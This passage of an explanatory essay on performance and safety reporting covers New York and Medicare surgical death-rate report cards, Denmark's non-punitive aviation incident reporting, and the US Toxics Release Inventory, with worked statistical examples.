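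Surgeons had not consented to that publicity, but they had more reason to trust New York's measure than hospitals had to trust Medicare's, because of the clinical data and the committee. Hospital leaders in New York later rated their state's report more highly than hospital leaders in California rated theirs, which relied on billing data.

Hospitals also used the results to improve care, which they could do even if no patients read the report. Doctors at St Peter's Hospital in Albany investigated a high death rate, found that the excess deaths were among emergency patients, and began to stabilise these patients before operating. The health department could press other hospitals with poor results to do similar reviews.

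Few patients seem to have done so. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein studied New York's results from 1989 to 2002. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* reported that patients who went to better-rated surgeons or hospitals had about half the risk of dying, yet ratings did not change hospitals' shares of patients. An earlier study by Mukamel and Mushlin had found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained patients, so the evidence is mixed. Jha and Epstein also found that poorly rated surgeons were more likely to stop practicing, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings*.

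### One surgeon's death rate, adjusted

Suppose that a surgeon performs 200 bypass operations and six patients die, a raw death rate of 3%. The average rate for the state is 2.5%. After adding up the patients' individual risks, the model predicts only four deaths, because these patients were healthier than average. The adjusted rate is:

(actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state rate = (6 ÷ 4) × 2.5% = 3.75%

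The adjustment makes the surgeon look worse because the raw rate did not account for how healthy the patients were. But six deaths is a small number, and if the same surgeon treated another 200 similar patients just as well, three might die, or nine. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Under that model, six deaths are compatible with a long-run average of 2.2 to 13.1 at the conventional 95% level. Putting those limits into the formula gives an adjusted rate between about 1.4% and 8.2%, so the surgeon's true rate could be well below average or three times the average.

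| Operations | Deaths | Expected deaths | Adjusted rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 2.50% | 0.7% to 6.4% |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 3.75% | 1.4% to 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 3.75% | 2.5% to 5.4% |
| 200 | 6 | 6 | 2.50% | 0.9% to 5.4% |

Two fewer deaths would have made the surgeon exactly average. With 1,000 operations and the same ratio of actual to expected deaths, the range barely excludes the state average. A surgeon who performs 200 operations every three years would need 15 years to reach that number, and by then the early results would be a poor measure of current skill. Hospitals perform more operations than individual surgeons, so their rates are more reliable, but one bad surgeon may not show up in a hospital's average.

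In the last row, the surgeon has the same six deaths as in the second row, but the model's expected number of deaths is six because the records show sicker patients. If the patients really were sicker, this correction is fair. If the surgeon only recorded more of their illnesses, the adjusted rate has improved without any improvement in care.

### Did the reports reduce deaths?

New York's early results showed a large fall in deaths after bypass surgery, which Hannan's team first reported in 1994. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, by Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, covered all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without other heart surgery in the state from 1989 to 1992. The raw in-hospital death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a drop of 21%, and the adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. Patients moving to busier surgeons did not explain the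 fall. Surgeons with few operations improved most, partly because some with high death rates stopped performing the surgery.

The adjusted rate fell much further than the raw rate because hospitals reported that their patients were getting sicker. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld questioned those reports in 1995. Between 1989 and 1991, for example, the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, which is very fast for a real change in patients' health. Hospitals might have produced this rise without lying, if they had overlooked real illnesses in 1989 and began recording them once they saw that the records affected their ratings. An audit can catch invented illnesses but can't make the earlier records complete, so the 41% figure probably overstates the improvement.

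Raw death rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on what hospitals record about risk. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used national Medicare data to compare New York with the rest of the country. Between 1987 and 1992, raw deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally, according to a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). But more than half of New York's improvement matched the national trend, and some may have come before 1989, when the state began collecting its data.

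Massachusetts is a more direct comparison, because it had no statewide reporting of surgical outcomes. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), William Ghali and colleagues examined operations there in 1990, 1992 and 1994. They found a fall in adjusted mortality similar to those claimed for New York and for northern New England, where surgeons had run their own improvement programme. Better surgical technique could have reduced deaths in all these places. Medicare's list also covered Massachusetts hospitals until 1993, but it is unlikely to explain the fall, because the response to it elsewhere was weak.

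Later evidence is more favourable to reporting. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan found lower adjusted mortality among Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999 in regions with public reporting or formal improvement programmes. New Jersey, the only region to start a programme during those years, was the only one with a significant fall in adjusted mortality. Hannan helped to design New York's model, and regions that adopt such programmes may differ from others in ways that also affect mortality. The New Jersey result is stronger evidence because it shows a change over time, but it comes from only one state.

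The reports therefore probably helped reduce deaths among patients who had surgery, by well under 41%. This estimate excludes patients whom surgeons declined to operate on.

### Whether surgeons avoided sick patients

A surgeon can lower their adjusted death rate by refusing patients who are sicker than their records suggest. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain that surgeons might avoid very sick patients even if the adjustment were right on average, because a few unlucky deaths could put them at the bottom of a public ranking, while good luck would help them less. Bad surgeons might also avoid these patients to hide their lack of skill. If good and bad surgeons differ most in their results with the sickest patients, a bad surgeon who treats only healthy patients is hard to tell from a good one.

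Pennsylvania began publishing similar reports in November 1992. In a survey there, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of the reports they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Surgeons who disliked the reports had a reason to exaggerate, but the cardiologists' answers support what the surgeons said.

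Peterson and colleagues looked for signs that New York surgeons were turning patients away and found none. California Healthline's *A Review Of New York's Bypass Scorecards* reported that the share of residents aged 65 and over who had bypass surgery outside the state fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. That share should have risen if surgeons were refusing patients. Elderly patients also became more likely to have the operation, and those who had it were sicker on average than before. However, surgery can become more common overall even as the sickest patients lose access to it, and patients whom surgeons refuse may not have the operation anywhere.

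Dranove and colleagues tried to include those patients by studying elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency and patients usually go to whichever hospital first receives them, so the reports should have had little effect on who entered this group. In 1994, 16% of these patients had bypass surgery. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, once the reports could have influenced decisions, with changes in other states over the same period. This removes national trends, provided nothing else caused heart care in the two states to diverge from the rest.

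The study found that surgeons performed more bypass operations after the reports began, but shifted toward healthier patients. Sick patients were more likely to reach hospitals suited to them, one of the benefits supporters of reporting had predicted. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, an NBER summary, reports that doctors and hospitals avoided all kinds of heart procedures for sicker patients, who then had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. The study concluded that the reports had harmed patients and society, at least in the short run.

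The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that more patients had surgery. Peterson and colleagues found that New York's surgical patients became sicker over time. Dranove and colleagues asked whether surgical patients became healthier relative to those in other states. Both changes could have happened if patients elsewhere were becoming sicker faster. Dranove and colleagues' design is better for detecting avoidance of sick patients because it includes people who did not have surgery. But they had only two states with reports and, for Pennsylvania, only two years of results. Hospitals might need longer than that to improve their care, whereas a surgeon can start refusing patients immediately.

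### Medicare's second attempt

Medicare resumed publishing death rates in June 2007. By then HCFA had become the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), and hospitals were used to reporting on procedures, which most had done since 2003. CMS began with deaths within 30 days of admission for only two conditions, heart attack and heart failure, at more than 4,000 hospitals. Researchers from Yale and Harvard designed the risk adjustment. This time hospital associations supported the release, according to California Healthline's *Federal Agency Posts Hospitals' Cardiac Death Rates Online*.

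CMS gave up much of the information in exchange for that support. It published only whether each hospital's death rate was better than, worse than or no different from what one would expect of an average hospital with similar patients, and left out the rates themselves. For heart attack, 17 hospitals were better and seven worse. For heart failure, 38 were better and 35 worse. More than 98% were in the middle group. The Institute of Medicine's *Health Data in the Information Age* (1994) had called for enough detail to compare all providers, not just the extremes. It had also asked publishers to show how likely it was that differences were due to chance. CMS was so cautious about chance differences that it left readers unable to compare the hospitals in the middle group.

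The cause was partly the method, which blends a small hospital's results with those of other hospitals. Suppose the national death rate is 16% and a hospital loses six of its 20 heart attack patients, or 30%. Because 20 patients are so few, the model might give the hospital's own rate a weight of only 10%:

(0.1 × 30%) + (0.9 × 16%) = 17.4%

A hospital with 1,000 patients and the same raw rate might have a weight of 90%, which would give it a blended rate of 28.6%. Harlan Krumholz of Yale, who led the design, defended the caution, arguing that an official should be very confident before declaring a hospital abnormal. Hannan objected that hospitals treating few patients tend to have worse results. Blending their results with the national average can therefore hide poor care as well as bad luck.

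Edward George and colleagues tested this objection in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015). A single small hospital has too few patients to check the prediction for it, so they combined many hospitals and checked the predictions for the group. Using records of 377,615 heart attack patients at 4,289 hospitals, they found that Medicare's model made many of the smallest hospitals look better than they were, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. One remedy is to blend a small hospital's results with those of hospitals of similar size, which still reduces the effect of chance without assuming that small hospitals are as good as large ones.

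Hospital leaders came to accept public reporting far more than they had in 1990. For *Attitudes of Hospital Leaders Towards Publicly Reported Measures of Health Care Quality*, Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2014) surveyed them about Medicare's published measures. About 75% agreed that public reporting of deaths, readmissions, procedures and patients' experience encouraged improvement, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. In Berwick and Wald's earlier survey, 70% had rated the data poor for their own hospital's use. The two surveys used different questions, so the figures don't measure the change exactly.

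Acceptance did not necessarily save lives. A study by Cornell and University of Michigan researchers, covered in Reason's *Medicare's Public Reporting Initiative Fails to Reduce Mortality*, found that the programme had not reduced deaths from heart attack or pneumonia beyond existing trends and had reduced deaths from heart failure only modestly. A hospital has little reason to change when it is in a middle group with 98% of its peers.

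CMS later published the adjusted rates as well as the groups, added more conditions and moved the results to a website called Care Compare. Under its payment rules for the 2026 fiscal year, part of what Medicare pays a hospital also depends on death rates for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease and bypass surgery. Hospitals can therefore lose money over results that would once have brought only bad publicity, even if patients never look at the figures. This also gives hospitals more reason to record every illness their patients have.

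New York's programme is now in its fourth decade and still reports on individual surgeons as well as hospitals. Its results take years to appear; the figures for operations in 1999 came out in September 2002. This delay matters more to a patient choosing a surgeon than to the hospitals, which hold their own records.

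## Denmark's compulsory and confidential aviation reports

Aviation regulators usually have no independent record of near misses, whereas Medicare could count hospital deaths from Social Security records whether or not hospitals cooperated. If a pilot enters the wrong data, strays from the planned altitude and corrects the mistake, the crew may be the only people who know. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting such events compulsory, protected people from punishment for what they reported, and required the regulator to keep the reports secret.

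### Why pilots and controllers kept quiet

Danish pilots already reported some in-flight irregularities to the regulator, Statens Luftfartsvæsen. In autumn 1997 journalists used the freedom of information law to obtain one airline's reports, and the airlines protested. Reports from pilots at Danish airlines fell from 356 in 1996 to 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999. These figures come from the government's notes to its bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (Folketinget, 2000). The regulator did not believe flying had become so much safer, and blamed the fall entirely on fear of publicity.

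That explanation is probably only partly right. At the 1996 rate, pilots would have filed about 237 reports by the end of August 1997, more than they actually filed in all of 1997. So the decline had probably begun before the journalists got the reports, although it continued for two years afterwards.

Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions, especially if they were partly at fault. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws this explanation from an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network of airlines, unions and aviation authorities, reports that in 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described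 the problem on prime-time television, and parliament's transport committee invited the association to make its case. The controllers helped to bring about the law that obliged them to report, whereas American hospital associations had opposed public reporting of medical errors.

### What the law changed

Parliament passed the law unanimously in May 2001, and the new reporting system started that August. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), the adopted text, lets the transport minister decide which events must be reported. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, airports and others must report them, and failing to do so can lead to a fine or up to four months in prison. But nobody who reports an event as the rules require can be punished for breaking aviation rules during it. Staff at the regulator commit a crime if they disclose a report to outsiders.

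The government thought it needed all of these measures. A penalty for silence would achieve little alone, because usually only the person involved would know there was anything to report. Immunity alone would not reassure a pilot who was afraid of press coverage. Immunity also dealt with a legal problem, since the European Convention on Human Rights limits how far a state can force people to supply evidence against themselves.

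The immunity protects only those who report. If a pilot reports that a controller let two aircraft get too close, the controller must also report the event to be protected. It doesn't matter who reports first, as long as both do so within 72 hours. People therefore have good reason to report anything a colleague might also have noticed.

The government considered anonymous reporting but decided against it. Danish aviation was so small that hiding a pilot's identity would have required leaving out the aircraft type, flight number and airports, and the rest would have been of little use. The regulator also wanted to be able to ask the reporter questions.

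The immunity does not cover accidents or incidents that create a concrete danger of one, which people must report to a separate accident investigation board. It also does not cover flying drunk, flying without a valid licence or certificate of airworthiness, or running commercial flights without permission. The controllers' association wanted immunity for any unintentional mistake, even one that nobody had to report. According to the record of the bill's first debate in Folketinget (2001), the minister refused because almost everyone would then have been immune unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

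### What the rise in reports shows

Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. GAIN records 40 to 50 reported losses of separation in the first year and 15 in the previous one. All 15 earlier reports therefore seem to have been losses of separation, while more than 900 of the new ones concerned other events. The new rules also required controllers to report technical failures and deviations from procedure, many of which were minor.

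The sixty-fold rise is therefore mostly due to a longer list of reportable events. Reported losses of separation, the fairer comparison, roughly tripled. If the true number stayed the same, controllers had previously been reporting at most about a third of them. That is still a large gain in candour about the events most likely to lead to a collision.

Reports to the regulator from the whole of Danish aviation also rose. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 24% (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, puts the increase in pilots' reports at more than 75%. But the new system replaced more than 20 forms with four, so some reports in the new pilots' category would previously have been counted elsewhere.

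People also kept reporting. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by the regulator's director of quality and analysis, gives a total of 20,722 reports by March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year. If the early rise had come only from publicity around the new law, the numbers should have dropped once the publicity faded.

These figures don't show that flying became safer, because the law raised the share of events that people reported. Differences in that share also distort comparisons between countries. In one European exercise in the early 2000s, about half of the participating states had reporting rates at most a tenth of the highest, which is unlikely to reflect a tenfold difference in safety. Accidents would be a better test, but a country as small as Denmark has too few serious ones for a change over several years to mean much.

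### How Denmark used the reports

The best evidence of a safety benefit concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. The early reports contained many events that could have led to an incursion, and in autumn 2002 the regulator began a campaign aimed at flying clubs, training schools and commercial operators. The regulator's analysis showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported incursions by Danish private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

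The campaign may have caused the rise by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall looks more like a real improvement, since the total number of reports in Danish aviation did not fall sharply at the same time. However, private pilots could have lost interest in reporting while airline pilots kept reporting, and readers could not tell this from the published totals.

Naviair set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists. They examine every loss of separation using radar and voice recordings, interview the controllers involved, and have ten weeks to write a report recommending changes. Most investigators still work as controllers, which makes their colleagues more willing to trust them. The department replies to each reporter when the report arrives and again when the analysis is finished, and controllers attend briefings on recent cases twice a year. Many hazards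 turned out to come from misunderstandings between controllers and pilots, so Naviair also began regular meetings with the airlines' safety officers.

Staff therefore knew what their reports were for, unlike Head Start's teachers. The regulator was less organised. Its annual reports consisted mainly of statistics until 2003. It planned to start classifying the reports it received by seriousness only in 2007, by which time it had about 20,000 of them. Christensen also acknowledged that choosing the right response to a problem was hard, and asked whether authorities were repeating old solutions.

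### Why the Americans gave the job to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit high ground, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. The crew had told United, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

In 1975 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded with a scheme for reporting such near misses. The FAA promised to limit punishment, but it also fined pilots and suspended their licences, so few pilots trusted it with reports of their own mistakes. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still operates.

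NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in some other way, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no others in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. As in Denmark, pilots therefore have an incentive to report a violation if they think someone else may have noticed it.

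The Danish regulator both receives reports and enforces the rules, an arrangement American pilots distrusted. Denmark made it work by writing immunity and confidentiality into law, so the regulator could not withdraw them when a case became embarrassing. The comparison is limited because the American system is voluntary and its reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. A Dutch proposal recommended Denmark's compulsory reporting and wide immunity, but with a separate body collecting the reports, as in the United States. This was partly because the Dutch inspectorate lacked expertise in human error.

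### From Denmark to the European Union

In June 2003 the EU adopted Directive 2003/42/EC, which required member states to set up compulsory and confidential reporting systems that did not punish reporters. Denmark needed only small changes to comply, such as adding ground handling staff. When the EU later considered revising the directive, member states raised the protection of reporters more often than any other issue, so the directive had evidently not resolved it. Eight of them also complained of unclear reporting rules and poor data.

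Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive in November 2015, applies directly in every member state. Individuals have 72 hours to report an event, and their organisation has another 72 to pass it to the national authority. Organisations must also analyse the events. If they find a safety risk, they must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days. The regulation forbids employers from penalising staff because of a report, whereas the Danish act deals only with punishment by the state. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

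The regulation's effect on safety is hard to measure because it took effect across the EU at once, leaving no member state without it for comparison, and because fatal airline accidents in Europe were already rare. The Danish system has at least lasted. A government bill from the 2020–21 Folketinget session reworded the clause on reporting but kept the minister's power to make rules for the regulator's preventive safety work.

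### Whether immunity protects the negligent

Non-punitive reporting can let people escape the consequences of dangerous behaviour. Danish sources disagree about how far the 2001 law allows this. SKYbrary's article states that the law gives no immunity for gross negligence, and a Social Democrat who supported the bill told parliament much the same. But the act contains no such exception, and according to the government's notes, immunity covers even intentional or grossly negligent breaches if no accident or incident followed. The notes are the better guide to what the government intended. The other accounts may reflect practice at Naviair, where investigators can give managers a reporter's name in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or declining competence. Managers can then retrain controllers or remove them from duty.

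As a result, immunity depends partly on luck. A pilot who deliberately ignores an assigned altitude can escape punishment if no other aircraft is nearby, but a pilot whose honest mistake nearly causes a collision cannot. The government replied that it was giving up little, since most of the offences would have brought fines of only 1,500 to 3,000 kroner. If people abused the immunity, the minister could remove an offence from the list of reportable events, which would make it punishable again.

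GAIN rejects a complete amnesty because employees themselves would find it unjust. In its foreword, the psychologist James Reason estimates that only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable, so an authority could punish those and still promise not to punish most people who report. But a pilot has to decide whether to report before knowing how an official will judge the mistake. New Zealand's regulator tried to reassure pilots by taking action only against recklessness, but aviation law there also made carelessness an offence, and the regulator thought this was why many people still hesitated to report. Denmark's wide immunity protects a few people who deserve punishment, but it leaves pilots less unsure about whether they will be punished for what they report.

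### Courts, journalists and passengers

Prosecutors may also want the reports, particularly after a crash, when earlier warnings could show who knew of the danger. The Danish act protects people who report minor events from punishment under aviation law, but not from every other kind of legal claim. The EU regulation leaves national criminal law in force and calls for aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance safety against the needs of justice. A controller who reports a mistake may therefore be safer in one country than in another.

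Journalists have had less success. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Dutch broadcaster RTL, which had sought information related to the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The court held that the regulation's confidentiality rules gave neither the public nor the media a right to such information.

This secrecy also prevents passengers from comparing airlines. In the Danish debate, Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party suspected that the bill protected the industry more than individual pilots. She asked why the public could not see reports with the names and dates removed. Kim Behnke of Freedom 2000 thought people would benefit more from knowing which pizzerias served spoiled meat than from reading about a corroded screw. The minister replied that there would be no reports without confidentiality.

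Keeping the reports confidential limits comparisons between airlines less than it seems to, because counts of reports alone can't show which airline is safer. The regulator gives airlines comparisons of their results, and the accident investigation board publishes its final reports. But Auken also wanted the public to be able to check on the regulator. The adopted law partly allowed this by requiring the regulator to publish reports about the information it receives. From 2004 the regulator's annual reports described its analysis and campaigns as well as the statistics, but outsiders could not compare that account with the warnings it had received.

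## The Toxics Release Inventory

Denmark offered pilots confidentiality and protection from punishment in return for their reports. The US Congress offered factories neither when it required them to report the toxic chemicals they release. The government publishes the figures for each plant, and neighbours, newspapers and campaigners can use them against the company. If a reporting system needs the willing support of those who report, this one should have failed.

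Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Until then nobody had tracked toxic emissions in the United States, as Bui explains in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005). The inventory rested on the premise that companies would cut their releases once the public could see them, and it set no limits on those releases.

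### What plants report and how they estimate it

At first the duty applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or used more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. Each plant reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how many pounds of the chemical it released to air, water and land each year. The list grew from just over 300 substances to more than 600 by 1995. In 1998 the EPA extended the duty to several other heavily polluting industries, whose figures first became public in 2000, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland. More than 21,000 facilities now report.

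Few reporting plants measure what leaves their chimneys, and the EPA doesn't require them to. A plant can instead estimate its release of a chemical by subtracting the quantity in its products from the quantity it bought, one of the methods the National Academies have examined. Suppose a plant buys 10,000 pounds of a solvent and calculates that 9,500 pounds went into its products. It reports a release of 500 pounds. If the product figure is just 190 pounds (2%) too high, the plant released 690 pounds, 38% more than it reported.

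Another method is to multiply the plant's activity by an emissions factor, the average emission rate for that kind of process. Many of these factors are decades old. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation that investigated the inventory, the EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that the factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries.

### Who used the figures

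Journalists used the inventory's data from the start. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that after the first release, in June 1989, newspapers were more likely to write about firms that had reported more pollution. In 2008 USA Today used the data in a computer model to estimate the concentrations of toxic chemicals in the air at schools. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, urged companies to look up how the newspaper had depicted them (*USA Today Article "Toxic Air and America's Schools"*, 2008). ProPublica later mapped more than a thousand places where industrial air pollution raised the risk of cancer, and residents responded with petitions and crowded public meetings.

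Campaigners republished the data for local readers. The best evidence that they had some effect is a comparison of states described in Cohen's *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), a review written for the campaign group Environmental Defense. Reported releases fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations. But those states may also have had stricter laws or cleaner new factories.

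How much ordinary residents responded is less clear. Bui and Mayer found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, which suggests that buyers either didn't know the figures or didn't care. But Sanders studied a later expansion of the data and found that households did revise their beliefs about local pollution. Residents may have had more to learn from the later figures if they had previously underestimated pollution from the plants those figures covered.

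Plant managers had the easiest access to the information and the expertise to understand it. Many corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched their competitors' figures to see how their own company ranked. The EPA encouraged this interest with its 33/50 Program, in which companies volunteered to cut releases of certain chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The data were of little use to financial analysts because the format didn't help them judge a company's performance.

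### What happened to share prices

Investors nevertheless seem to have reacted on the first day. Hamilton used an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of some news with what one would have expected without the news. The usual calculation is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading. If a company has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, its shares should rise by 0.6% when the market rises by 0.5%. If they fall by 0.2% instead, the abnormal return is −0.8%, or a loss of $8 million for a company worth $1 billion.

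Hamilton found statistically significant negative abnormal returns for firms that reported to the inventory, with an average loss of $4.1 million on the day the data were released. In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the firms with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than other firms in their industry.

This looks like a complete chain from disclosure to cleaner factories, but Bui found a weakness in the first link. Event studies usually assume that each company's abnormal return is independent of the others. That is reasonable if the news about each company arrives on a different day, but the EPA published everyone's figures at once. Any other news that affected polluting industries that day would have moved many of the shares together. If N firms have abnormal returns with the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another,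 the usual formula understates the standard error of their average by this factor:

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 100 firms and a correlation of only 0.05, the true standard error is about 2.4 times what the usual formula gives. A result that seemed very unlikely to be chance could then be ordinary chance variation.

Bui corrected for this in a study of oil companies and found no significant fall around the release dates. That doesn't refute Hamilton's result for other industries. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found negative abnormal returns among German companies when a European emissions register came out. It used a multivariate model that can allow for companies' shares moving together.

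The link from share prices to emissions is also uncertain. Firms whose shares fell sharply may have had unexpectedly high releases, and they probably also had more ways to cut them cheaply. Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 study, acknowledged in 2001 that nobody fully understood how the inventory had induced firms to act. He also noted that expected fines and cleanup costs, without any damage to a firm's reputation, can explain the whole fall in its share price after an oil spill.

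### How much of the fall in releases was real

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, which the EPA presented as proof that the law worked. No earlier figures exist to show whether releases were already falling, and some of the decline may have come from changes in how plants calculated their releases.

Some factories add acid to their wastewater to neutralise it. Under EPA rules, acid consumed this way counts as zero release if the treated water is close enough to neutral, but an evaluation in the archive of NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, found factories reporting it as released. If a plant had reported 50,000 pounds of this acid and then learned the rule, its reported releases would fall by 50,000 pounds with no change in its operations.

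Errors can also create a false increase. A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some chromium compounds cause cancer, so ProPublica's reporters thought they had found a disaster. Then they learned that Boeing had told Oregon's regulator it released only 0.53 pounds of the most dangerous form in 2016. In its federal reports, the company had counted the chromium it bought without subtracting what stayed on the aircraft or in its pollution controls. EPA staff had asked about the figures, but Boeing told them they were accurate, and the agency seems not to have pursued the matter further.

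ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29% said that their reports contained errors. Because these plants were chosen for their alarming figures, they would have been more likely than a random sample to include overstatements. Companies are also quicker to correct a figure that overstates their pollution than one that understates it. Understatement may be common too. In 2004 environmental groups estimated that national releases of some carcinogens were four to five times what plants had reported.

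Independent measurements are a better test. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at the EPA's pollution monitors. Measured pollution did not always fall as much as the large drops in reported emissions implied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and plants too small to report, so the two would not match exactly even if every report were accurate.

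They therefore also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of data that range from very small to very large values, 1 is the first digit far more often than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each digit d:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of figures start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. If the measured concentrations of a chemical follow a falling pattern like this, honest and careful reports of its emissions probably should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. The test can't distinguish lying from rounding or crude estimation, but it suggests that plants reported inaccurate figures for these two chemicals. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) suggests that accuracy has since improved, at least for lead.

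A plant can also reduce its reported total by switching to a substance that isn't on the list or by moving a dirty process to a supplier. Bui chose oil refineries partly because they can't easily switch materials, since crude oil makes up over 90% of what they use. Their reported air releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, while their output rose. They also used more of several toxic materials while releasing less of them. Toxic releases to water increased by more than half, but the increase in pounds was a small fraction of the reduction in air releases. So if their reports are roughly right, refineries really became cleaner.

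Publicity was probably not the main reason toxic releases fell. Refineries had lower toxic releases if they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the law already limited, or were in areas with stricter rules on it. Toxic releases relative to capacity were also lower in states that had set numerical targets for reducing them. Bui concludes that the inventory most likely helped by giving state and local governments the data they needed for stricter rules of their own. If so, regulators were more important users of the data than investors were, much as with American mortgage data.

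### Did companies have to accept it?

Industry never fully accepted the inventory. Trade associations complained that it exposed companies' secrets, and they may have been right. One company official told Cohen that he had tried to work out his own firm's production process from public emissions and permit data and had come within a few percentage points.

Plants reported anyway. EPA penalties over the inventory are almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting a wrong number. Failing to report is also easier to prove, because an inspector only has to show that a plant used enough of a listed chemical to have to report. Brehm and Hamilton (1996) studied an enforcement drive in Minnesota that found many plants that had not reported, but these were mostly small polluters, so adding them barely changed the state's total.

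Requiring companies to report did much less to make their reports accurate. A company certifies its own estimate and can revise it at any time. After the EPA decided that the gas ethylene oxide was 30 times more likely to cause cancer than it had thought, several plants lowered the emissions in their old reports, and much of the recorded problem disappeared. The EPA calls plants whose figures have changed sharply, but without measurements it can rarely prove that an estimate is wrong. Oregon's regulator asks for the calculations behind each figure and checks them, which is why it had the correct number for Boeing.

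The government therefore didn't need companies' buy-in to get plants to file reports, but the law also required little of the plants. They didn't have to measure or reduce their releases, and they could choose how to estimate them. If Congress had required continuous monitoring or fined companies for every pound released, they would have had far more reason to resist and more reason to falsify the figures.

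The inventory has also lasted because Congress required it by statute. The head of the EPA cannot abolish it on their own authority, the way Bruce Vladeck could stop Medicare's list of hospital death rates. The inventory also gained users in newsrooms, state agencies and campaign groups, the kind of organised support that Fung and colleagues associate with systems that improve. By 2004 about 35 states had passed broader right-to-know laws on toxic pollution. Federal officials extended the reporting rules for long-lasting toxic chemicals in 1999 and for lead in 2001.

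### The greenhouse gas programme

The EPA also runs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which many reporting companies have defended. It generally applies to industrial sites that emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, to suppliers of fuels and industrial gases whose products would emit that much, and to sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers report. Their figures are public, and the EPA used them to compile the national inventory of emissions, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026).

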